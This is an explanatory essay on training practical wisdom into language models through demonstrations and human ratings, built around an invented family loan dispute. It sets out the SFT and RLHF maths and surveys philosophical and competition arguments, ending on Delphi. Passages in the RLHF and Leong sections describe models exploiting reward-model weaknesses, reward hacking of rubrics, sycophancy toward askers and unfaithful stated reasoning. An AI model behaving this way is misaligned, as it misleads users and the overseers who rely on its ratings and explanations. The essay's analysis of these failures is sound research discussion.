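# Can a machine be trained to be wise? Learning practical judgement from human demonstrations and feedback

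## What practical wisdom is and how models learn from examples and ratings

Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations where values conflict, facts are uncertain and no rule settles the matter. Aristotle called it *phronesis* in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and distinguished it from scientific knowledge and craft. Philosophers have argued about it since, and psychologists have recently built empirical models of it. It now concerns engineers too, because people ask language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for advice about their jobs, health and families. Developers shape the answers partly by showing a model examples of good responses and partly by having people rate the responses it produces.

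### A quarrel over money

*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and other psychologists and computer scientists, illustrates wisdom with a woman called Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. Willa uses her life experience to explain why they should compromise for now and put their relationship as siblings first in the long run.

In an invented version of the case, the daughter lent the son 6,000 dollars three years ago. He has paid nothing back, she has stopped coming to family dinners, and Willa asks an adviser what to say to them. The adviser could be a friend, a counsellor or a language model.

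Knowledge helps here, but it isn't enough. A well-informed adviser can tell Willa whether her son is legally bound to repay an unwritten loan, but that doesn't settle whether her daughter should press for the money. Intelligence isn't enough either. Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and he considers it praiseworthy only if the goal is good. A clever adviser might draft a message that makes the son feel so guilty that he pays by Friday, and the family might be worse off for it.

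The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains practical wisdom as something a morally mature adult has and a nice adolescent lacks. Both mean well, but the adolescent is more likely to make a mess of things, because he doesn't know how to bring about the benefit he intends or has a mistaken idea of what benefits people. A kind-hearted adviser with the same failing might tell Willa to repay the loan herself and let her daughter believe the money came from her son. This is close to the encyclopedia's own example, which is hiding a hurtful truth from someone who really needs to know it.

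Aristotle defines practical wisdom as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He insists that it deals with particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars from experience, which is why, he says, the young can excel at mathematics and still not be practically wise. He also recommends listening to what experienced people say even when they can't prove it, because experience has given them an eye to see with. This can be read, generously, as an argument for learning from examples. But he also holds that someone who arrives at the right act through a false premise has not deliberated well.

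### Strategies for problems that defeat calculation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that no one has yet published a detailed specification of the knowledge that practical wisdom involves. Johnson and colleagues offer something closer to one. They define wisdom as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. In the preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable, and most of them turn up in Willa's family:

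- *Incommensurable*: the conflicting values do not fit on one scale. No exchange rate converts 6,000 dollars into a brother.
- *Transformative*: the outcome changes what the person wants. If the daughter breaks with her brother she may, in five years, no longer miss him, and it is unclear whether her present or her later preferences should count.
- *Radically uncertain*: no one can list all the possible outcomes, or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary.
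- *Chaotic*: small differences at the start grow into large ones later. One badly worded text message might do it.
- *Non-stationary*: the underlying process changes over time, so past experience stops being a guide. Perhaps the son had a job three years ago.
- *Out-of-distribution*: the situation lies far beyond the adviser's experience or data. Willa has refereed many quarrels, but maybe none that involved a gambling debt.
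- *Computationally explosive*: a best answer exists, but calculating it would take infeasible resources. (This one fits chess better than families.)

People cope with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, each of which yields a candidate solution. Some are rules of thumb, like "prioritize family relationships". Others are stories about how events will unfold, or formal procedures such as the risk scores that doctors calculate. There are many such strategies and they conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost".

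So a wise person also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. She uses it to notice missing facts, such as whether the son lost his job or bought a car, to choose between conflicting strategies, and to check whether the resulting advice makes sense. The authors note that Willa would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Whether telling both children to compromise is good advice therefore depends on a fact missing from the question put to the adviser.

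The ancient and modern accounts differ on whether wisdom requires virtue. Aristotle thinks that nobody can be practically wise without being good, since vice distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most psychological models put concern for others near the centre of wisdom. But they raise the possibility that, among people who have to keep dealing with each other, looking after the common good is often the most effective policy, even for the self-interested. This matters for training because a record of good advice shows what the adviser said but reveals much less about what the adviser cared about.

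### Learning from demonstrations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the methods that follow, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy.

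Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. Developers collect demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a good response, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. They do it by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the demonstrated response, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The sum covers only the response. Lambert explains that developers mask out the prompt so that the model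 learns to answer letters like Willa's rather than write them.

Suppose an experienced family counsellor writes the demonstration for Willa's question, and to keep the example simple, the whole response is the three tokens "Ask him why". Before training, the model gives these tokens the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.61$. After some training, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.12, so the model produces the counsellor's answer twelve times as often as before, and the loss has dropped to 2.12.

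The loss depends only on the tokens the counsellor wrote, not on the counsellor's reasons for writing them. "Find out what happened" might be just as wise, but the model gets no credit for it. In practice, a model trained on thousands of demonstrations does learn more than exact wordings, though the loss doesn't specify what else it learns.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, add further limits. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety it is hard to name a single correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. (Aristotle drew a related line: practical wisdom issues commands about what to do, while what he called "understanding" only judges what somebody else says on the same matters.)

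### Learning from comparisons

In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and people called raters compare them. For example, the model might write two answers for Willa.

- **Answer A**: Before you urge a compromise, find out why your son hasn't paid. If he can't, help them agree on small instalments. If he can and won't, your daughter has a fair complaint, and he should hear that from you.
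- **Answer B**: Money comes and goes, but they will be siblings all their lives. Ask your daughter to let it go for the sake of the family.

Five raters read both. Four prefer A and one prefers B.

Developers use such votes to train a reward model. This is usually another copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect the numbers to the votes they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

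$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim C}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

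where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model, $C$ for the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ for the response that won a given comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost.

Let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. If $d=0$, the formula predicts that 50% of raters will choose A, and the average loss over the five votes is 0.693. If $d=3$, it predicts 95%, but the average loss falls only to 0.649 because the single vote for B now adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.500, when $d=\log 4\approx 1.386$. The predicted probability of choosing A is then exactly 0.8, the share of raters who chose it.

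The 0.8 is a prediction of the share of raters who would prefer A, not the probability that A is the wiser answer. If the fifth rater has mediated family disputes for twenty years and the other four have never dealt with one, her vote still counts as one of five.

Only the difference between the scores affects how well they fit the votes. Rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.386 and 100, so comparisons alone can't establish that an answer is good. Lambert points out that a "chosen" answer is better than the alternative on the screen, but both may be wrong.

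The formula also puts every answer on one scale. Suppose the raters prefer B to a third answer, C, again by four to one. A's reward must then exceed C's by $2\log 4$, and the formula predicts that A beats C with probability 16/17, about 94%. If the raters instead lean towards C over A, which could easily happen when different pairs bring different values to mind, no set of rewards fits all three results. Lambert warns that measured preferences may not be transitive in this way, and that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions into one number. Developers assume a single scale before they collect any ratings, and this is a strong assumption for problems that are hard because the values involved share no scale.

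A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers can score an answer to Willa that no person has read. The standard early example is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, and its data covered roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 prompts for comparisons. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a single ranking could provide as many as 36 pairs. Any two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

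### Optimising against the learned reward

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

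$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In these formulas, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The dot in $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means the whole distribution over responses. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model produced by SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference, and is zero when the two are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

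The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model being trained may drift from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

To see the trade-off, let the model choose between A and B only, let the reference give each a probability of 0.5, and set the rewards to 1.386 and 0, with $\beta=1$. A model that stays put earns an average reward of 0.693 and pays no penalty. One that always answers A earns 1.386 and pays 0.693, so it nets 0.693 as well. The best policy gives A 80% of the time. It earns 1.109, pays 0.193 and nets 0.916. In general the optimal probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which for this example gives:

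| $\beta$ | Probability of answer A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 |

At $\beta=1$ the model gives each answer as often as the raters chose it. At $\beta=0.1$ Willa will practically never see answer B, even though one rater in five chose it. A developer may well want that, since a chatbot that gives the less popular answer to one user in five looks erratic, but the model's answers no longer reflect how much the raters disagreed.

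The objective also covers only a short time. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. If Willa follows the advice and regrets it by Christmas, her regret won't change any term in the formula.

### How soon and how surely people can check an answer

Willa's family could bring a model easier problems than this one, such as calculating how much the son now owes. If the loan carried 4% interest, compounded yearly, he owes $6{,}000\times1.04^3$, or 6,749.18 dollars. Anyone can check that figure with a calculator, and nothing that happens later will show it to be wrong.

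Suppose the daughter then wants a small program that works out repayment schedules. A programmer can write tests for it, for instance that the instalments add up to the debt, and run them in a moment. This check is less reliable, because the program may pass every test and still fail on a case no one thought of, such as a month in which the son pays double.

Willa's advice is harder to judge, because it might take years to see how things turn out. Even if the brother and sister are on good terms by then, they may have ended up that way whatever she said, and no one can observe what would have happened if she had given different advice. The two may also disagree about whether it went well, for example if the sister got her money back and the brother moved to another city.

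For tasks whose answers can be checked, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that compares final answers or runs tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as highly effective in mathematics and coding. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify whether a response is correct.

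A goal is a *hard-to-measure target* if no one can easily and reliably check, when giving feedback, whether a response has achieved it. Wise advice, a sound business strategy and a good choice of research problem are all examples. Developers training for such a target have to use a *proxy*, something they can measure instead. In Willa's case, the target is advice that serves her family well, and the proxy is the approval of five people who have read two short paragraphs about strangers. Reward modelling adds another step between the training and the target, because the model then maximises a prediction of that approval.

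A newer technique makes the proxy more detailed. Developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as "asks why the son has not paid", and a second language model checks a response against each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this technique depends strongly on the quality of the second model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the rubric is still a proxy, because training optimises a model to pass the rubric as the second model applies it. For example, a response that asks Willa why her son hasn't paid would meet that criterion even if she had explained why in her first sentence.

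*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes an example of this difficulty. The researchers first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, including whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class, which a rater can mostly answer by reading the text. A rater judging whether the advice to Willa is wise would also have to speculate.

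## The proposal to train wisdom directly, and the arguments for and against

In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* (2024), Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, calls training on demonstrations and ratings "the direct approach" and compares it with three alternatives. He wrote the piece as bullet points for an essay competition and describes his assessments as "hot-takes". They are still a good place to start, because he asks of every method how powerful it is, how practical it is, how well it copes with new situations, and how likely it is to produce a model that works against the people using it.

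### Four ways to build a wise adviser

- *Direct training*: developers use SFT and then RLHF, with wise answers as the target.
- *Imitation*: developers choose particular people they consider wise and fine-tune a separate model on the words of each, ideally without any reinforcement learning.
- *Explicit principles*: researchers first work out what wisdom is, and then build a model that gives advice according to their theory.
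- *Fixed maxims*: the model can only pick from a set list of sayings and anecdotes, guided by past users' ratings. Leong calls this the scattergun approach.

Direct training would give Willa a single reply similar to answer A. Imitation might give her the views of three named family counsellors, who might disagree. The maxims might give her "neither a borrower nor a lender be", but that advice would come three years too late to help her.

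Leong's verdicts come out roughly as follows.

| Method | Power | Feasibility | Risk that the model exploits its raters | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | High | High | Severe | Debatable |
| Imitation | Depends on who takes part | Good data may be hard to get | Lower | Probably very good |
| Explicit principles | High if the theory is complete, otherwise much lower | Low | Lower, though people must still rate how well the model follows the principles | Best if complete, otherwise large blind spots |
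| Fixed maxims | Low | High | Limited, since the model can't write its own text | Rather poor |

He thinks wisdom is probably too varied to reverse-engineer, even in fifty years, because each new theory would expose huge blind spots in the one before. The maxims are easy to build but too weak to help much. The remaining options are direct training and imitation.

### What could go wrong with direct training

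Leong grants that optimisation is very powerful and that direct training is already the standard way to build a chatbot, but he worries about applying that power to a target people measure badly. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, and he expects this problem to be worse for wisdom.

People disagree about what is wise, and it can take a long time and many kinds of situation to find out whether someone was wise. Raters also bring assumptions they don't notice. All five of Willa's raters, for example, might assume that a brother and sister ought to make up. They would then prefer other answers to one that questioned this, and nothing in the data would show why.

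Leong also expects sycophancy, because questions about how to live tend to reveal what the asker already thinks. If Willa writes that her daughter "can't let go of" the money, it's fairly clear which child she blames. An answer can also be wise on one reading and foolish on another. A rater might approve "put the relationship first" because she takes it to mean that the quarrel shouldn't end in estrangement, but Willa could read it as a reason to tell her daughter to forget the debt.

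His other complaint is that pooling many raters blends views that only make sense separately. The investor Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice might be bad for both purposes. Pooling can even produce contradictions when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters judge three statements about the loan:

| | The son could pay if he tried | Anyone who can repay a sibling should | The son should pay now |
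|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | agree | agree | agree |
| Rater 2 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Rater 3 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Majority | agree | agree | disagree |

A model trained to match the majority's verdict on each statement would give Willa three inconsistent answers: that her son can pay, that people who can pay should, and that he doesn't have to.

Leong lists several possible repairs: averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models, training a second model to flag sycophantic or manipulative answers, looking for signs of sycophancy in the model's internal activity, and adding training for consistency. The version of direct training he finds most promising is to "smash all of these different methods together and hope for the best".

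The objection that people disagree about what is wise applies to any adviser, including a human one. Sycophancy and contradiction are specific predicted faults, so developers can look for them and perhaps fix them. Slow validation means that a developer might succeed without being able to confirm it. This is a much more serious problem for ratings than for demonstrations, because in RLHF the raters' verdicts are also the training signal. Training can't correct an error that raters can't see, and may well reinforce it. But a model might learn a great deal from demonstrations, such as an experienced counsellor's letters, even if nobody could prove that the letters were wise. Leong's preferred alternative keeps the demonstrations.

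### Asking what a particular person would say

Leong prefers imitation chiefly because it is easier to check whether X would give an answer than whether the answer is wise. Finding out whether an answer is wise might take years and some serious mistakes. Developers can check whether X would give it by asking X or, if X is dead, by holding back some of X's writings and testing whether the model predicts them.

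Besides confirming or denying the model's answers, living participants can answer the questions on which the model is least certain, reconsider places where they seem to contradict themselves, and write out reasoning they would normally skip. Leong adds that they would be paid for being themselves, rather than for applying a company's idea of a good answer, as raters are. He also thinks a model that deceives people about what X would say is less dangerous than one that deceives them about what is true.

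Under Leong's draft plan, developers would train a model first on internet text, then on cleaner text, and then on serious discussions and philosophy essays. Next they would train it on the words of everyone they had chosen, and finally make a separate version for each person. A user could consult several of these advisers and let them argue. Leong thinks their disagreements would remind users to be skeptical of each one. He thinks people might be much less critical of advice from an AI trained "to be wise".

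This makes checking easier, but partly because the check now measures how closely the machine matches X, not how wise it is. A perfect copy of X is only as wise as X, and somebody had to choose X. If ordinary raters can't tell which of two answers to Willa is wiser, it's not obvious that a developer can tell which of two counsellors is wiser. Leong replies that direct training also involves a subjective choice, and that naming the people makes the choice visible, so different groups can choose differently. That is a good argument for transparency, but it doesn't make the choice more likely to be right.

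The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Wise people may refuse to take part, and those who have died can't supply more data. Researchers can test how faithfully a model imitates a person, as they did with a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. But such tests are weakest on questions the person has never considered and might answer badly, which is where advice matters most.

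The two methods are also similar in that the supervised loss is the same whether one counsellor or forty contractors wrote the demonstrations. Imitation differs by keeping each person's views separate and, if possible, avoiding ratings.

In a companion essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests that wisdom might build on itself, since a wiser person is better at telling who gives wise advice and which assumptions to question. He doubts that direct training would start this process, because he expects the process to require more subjectivity than a pool of raters allows. Under any training method, poor judgement could also build on itself, since people who rely on a poor adviser may get worse at choosing the next one.

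### How the judges and Leong himself saw it

The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, and Leong's essays won 4,000 dollars, the third-largest prize. His original entry argued mainly for imitation, but he toned this down after the judges gave feedback. One judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, valued the overview more than the argument and was not convinced that imitation is best. She remarked that bullet points often hide gaps that show up when she tries to write the argument out. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, nominated the entry for a top prize because it weighed rival proposals and the obstacles to each.

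Gabriel Recchia's entry came closer to direct training. He proposed building datasets for skills relevant to wisdom, such as detecting errors and spotting misleading statements. Nguyen liked the proposal's practicality but pointed out that Recchia hadn't analysed whether more training data helps in the domain of wisdom, and the case for direct training depends on that.

Oscar Delaney argued against making AI systems wise. He sees wisdom as more intuition than careful reasoning, so others have to accept it on faith, and he would prefer systems whose justifications people can check. This objection is strong against a system that gives advice without explaining it, but weaker against wisdom as Johnson and colleagues define it, because an adviser who notices a missing fact can say which fact is missing.

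Leong held his views less firmly by May 2025, when he published *Reflections on AI Wisdom, plus announcing Wise AI Wednesdays*. He still found imitation particularly promising, but thought it would be arrogant to call it the one true path without much more investigation. He also wanted people to work on theory and practice at the same time, since theorists can easily overlook a practical problem that decides whether a project works. He offered no new evidence for direct training. As he explains in the series *Wise AI Wednesdays*, he remains mainly interested in advisers, which would leave Willa to decide whether to send the message, rather than in agents that act directly in the world.

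### Why examples might teach what rules cannot

John McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that people can't write wisdom down, which would be a reason for developers to use demonstrations. However subtle a code of conduct is, he thinks, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong even to its author, who needn't have changed her mind about anything.

McDowell's example is kindness, which takes more than sparing people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and a person who couldn't recognise this would often do the wrong thing. "Don't upset your son" is a poor rule for Willa if her daughter has a fair claim on him. She could add an exception for fair claims, but then she'd want another for claims too small to be worth a quarrel, and another for sons who are already desperate. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess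 one virtue without the others. On his view, virtue is a single complex sensitivity to what a situation requires, and a person shows it by seeing which fact matters.

People do acquire this sensitivity, and with remarkably little teaching. McDowell describes a pupil who sees what to do in a few instances, hears some explanation of why, and can then handle new ones alone. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is much like this, except that it usually involves many more instances and often less explanation.

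But his explanation of how the pupil manages it is less encouraging. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, about someone who has been adding 2 each time and, on reaching 1000, carries on with 1004 and 1008. Compare two rules for the $n$th number in the series:

$$f(n)=2n \qquad\qquad g(n)=\begin{cases}2n & \text{if } n\le 500\\ 4n-1000 & \text{if } n>500\end{cases}$$

The rules $f$ and $g$ both give 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. The next number is 1002 under $f$ and 1004 under $g$. A learner who has seen only the first 500 numbers has no evidence for one rule over the other, and a supervised loss computed on them would be the same for both.

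McDowell thinks people are right to be confident that others will say 1002. He thinks this confidence rests on common human nature and shared ways of living, including a shared sense of what is similar to what. His paper therefore supports learning from examples for pupils who already see roughly the similarities their teachers see. It's hard to know whether a language model meets this condition. It was trained on an enormous written record of people blaming and forgiving each other, and it usually carries on from an example much as a person would. But it has never done things like lend someone money or miss a brother. McDowell was writing about people, and his argument doesn't settle how much of a shared life a written record can replace.

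Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a reason for more optimism. They begin with someone who learns that an action involved breaking a promise, and judges it wrong. When she hears that breaking the promise saved a life, she decides the action was right. She then learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Each change of mind follows a new piece of descriptive information, meaning a fact that one can state without moral words.

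They argue that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If right actions had nothing in common at the descriptive level, a learner would have nothing to pick up. So competent judgement must follow some pattern, even if nobody can state it.

A pattern of this kind can take account of a lot of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose funniness may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. No fixed weight for funniness can fit all three cases. Let $h$ be 1 if the remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let $c$ be 1 when a joke would be welcome, −1 when it would hurt, and 0 when it would make no difference. The product $hc$ then has the right sign in each case. Neural networks can learn interactions like this from examples,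 without being given the formula.

Not everyone accepts that the pattern exists. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defence of the view that the actions a moral word applies to share no descriptive feature. A pattern could also exist without being much use. Most philosophers on both sides agree that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way, which guarantees some true generalisations linking descriptive facts to moral verdicts. But according to the encyclopedia, these may be massively disjunctive, meaning little more than a list of cases joined by "or", and nobody could learn such a list from a sample.

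Direct training needs a pattern that is simple enough to learn from the examples developers can collect and that holds across the situations in which people will ask for advice. Philosophical argument alone can't settle whether there is one. McDowell and his opponents disagree about whether a pattern lies behind good judgement, but both sides accept that people learn good judgement from cases without anyone stating the rule. The encyclopedia also reports a more modest view of moral wisdom, as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances, and a model that met this standard would be worth having.

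Rudolf Laine, who won the competition's top prize, reached a similar conclusion from machine learning. He distinguishes working out a solution on the spot from applying the results of past data and computation, and argues that a lot of wisdom consists of the latter, which is also what a language model does. He adds that stored experience matters less when the world changes quickly. The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, objected that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise, because some practices survive only because they spread easily. A model trained on what people have written could pick up these practices along with the wise ones.

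### Experience, and reasoning that the loss does not reach

Aristotle observed that the young can excel at mathematics and still lack practical wisdom. He thought this was because they had too little experience of particular situations. That explanation applies less to a language model, which has at least second-hand knowledge of many such situations. Its training text describes more quarrels over money, for example, than any one person has seen.

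Standard training shows the model how people rated a piece of advice, but not what happened after someone followed it. An experienced adviser may have told someone to compromise, watched the family fall apart anyway, and been more careful the next time. Demonstrations can pass on much of the value of experience if it lies mostly in conclusions that people can put into words. But if the value lies in finding out that one was wrong, developers will need data about the consequences of advice. His remark is a reason to doubt certain kinds of training data, but it doesn't show that learning from examples must fail.

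Another objection, from Johnson and colleagues, is that typical training minimises a loss on the model's outputs rather than on its reasoning. This may favour sound reasoning indirectly, but an output can also please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They expect a system trained this way to often match a wise person's decisions without having the metacognition that makes the person wise.

Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful about rules of thumb, which people learn by trial and error and from one another. They think AI systems could do the same. They expect any attempt to write out all the rules to fail, as it did for expert systems, older AI programs built from hand-written rules. They suspect that metacognition is mainly a product of evolution, so training on experience alone may not produce it. They call this division a starting point and acknowledge that culture and upbringing also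 shape metacognition.

They suggest two changes to training. One is to train the model first to choose a strategy, such as recognising when it should be intellectually humble, and only then to carry it out well. With Willa's letter, the model would learn to notice that a crucial fact is missing before learning how to ask for it. The other is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer and to reward only the right combination. Suppose it advises Willa to find out why her son hasn't paid, but states its strategy as "take the side of the child she prefers". This response would not be reinforced, as it would be if the advice alone were rewarded.

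A model's stated strategy may not be what produced its advice. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations are often unfaithful to the reasoning behind their answers. A model could learn to write "I should find out why he stopped paying" before advice that it would have given anyway. Stating a strategy might still help, because the model's earlier words become input for the rest of its response and can influence the advice that follows. Anthropic has tried something related by training a model on reasons as well as choices.

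Johnson and colleagues also raise the possibility that no amount of training will be enough, just as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk. When a language model computes a token, no information flows back from its later layers to its earlier ones, and the model doesn't explicitly plan ahead. They concede that it can do some planning, such as preparing a rhyme in a poem.

If they are right about this, direct training of current models will fail even with better data. But this is the weakest of the arguments. A model can write a draft, read it back and revise it, which gives it a kind of feedback that a single pass through the network lacks. Johnson and colleagues count such written reasoning as metacognitive in a sense, and several of their proposed changes to architecture extend the idea. One would make the model pause and reassess whenever its confidence falls below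 a threshold, and another would add a separate module to criticise its reasoning. Developers could use either alongside demonstrations and ratings, so even if the architecture is flawed, they might need only to add to direct training, not replace it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Jacob Sparks, a runner-up in the competition, argues that current AI systems may make morally correct decisions without true moral reasoning. A model could plausibly do this for a while, but it is unclear whether it could do so reliably.

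Suppose developers have 1,000 letters like Willa's, each about a relative who hasn't repaid a loan. In 950 of them, the writer doesn't explain why the relative hasn't paid, so it is wise to ask. In the other 50, the writer does explain, so it is wise to use the explanation. One model always asks. A second model checks whether the writer has explained and responds accordingly, but it makes a mistake on 6% of each kind of letter.

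| | Correct on the 950 letters without an explanation | Correct on the 50 letters with one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the habit | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Model that checks | 893 | 47 | 940 |

A reward based on answers alone favours the habit by ten letters in a thousand. Another thousand letters from the same source would give the same ranking, so an ordinary test would seem to confirm that training had worked. But if half the people who write in after launch explain the missed payments, the model with the habit will be right half the time, while the one that checks will still be right 94% of the time.

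So a model can be reliably right for a bad reason as long as the situations it meets resemble those it trained on. It fails when the cue it relies on no longer matches what makes the answer wise, as in the number series, with the thousandth letter in place of the number 1000. A person who reads the letters can expose the habit without waiting for that failure by scoring the two kinds separately, because the model will get 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. But she has to think of sorting them that way. Although the relevant feature is obvious in a toy example, knowing which feature to vary in real advice, where no rule settles the matter, takes some of the judgement the developers hoped to train.

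For similar reasons, Johnson and colleagues want tests of wisdom to include the rich context of real situations and to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. They also think developers should introduce such systems slowly, because there is a limit to what anyone can learn about a system before it is in use. Willa couldn't settle the matter by trying both models. Her letter doesn't say why her son stopped paying, so she would probably get the same good advice from each.

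## Delphi: training on 1.7 million crowd judgements

Delphi was the largest early attempt to teach a machine moral judgement by example. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a few words about an action and got a verdict. "Helping a friend" returned "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" returned "it's bad". The public had sent Delphi more than four million queries by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues revised their paper about it, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They published an updated version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

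The developers trained Delphi only with supervised fine-tuning, so it shows what demonstrations can achieve without ratings or reinforcement learning. Its job is narrower than an adviser's. If Willa had typed in "asking my daughter to forget her brother's debt", she would have got a few words of approval or disapproval, but no suggestion that she find out why he stopped paying.

### From rules of thumb to a moral textbook

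The idea goes back to John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. A philosopher would ask many people to judge many moral situations, look for patterns in their judgements, state these as general principles and extend them to new cases. Rawls never tried it, and the technology of the time would not have allowed it. Jiang and colleagues used a neural network to learn the patterns and extend them to new cases.

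Delphi leaves out one of Rawls's steps, in which the philosopher writes the principles down so that other people can argue with them. It stores whatever it has learned in billions of numbers. That may suit anyone who thinks, as McDowell does, that good judgement can't be written down, but it also means that we can find out what Delphi has learned only by trying it on more cases.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines several older datasets. Most of it comes from Social Chemistry, whose everyday situations come from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers (people paid small sums for short online tasks) wrote rules of thumb about these situations. Each rule joins a judgement, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am".

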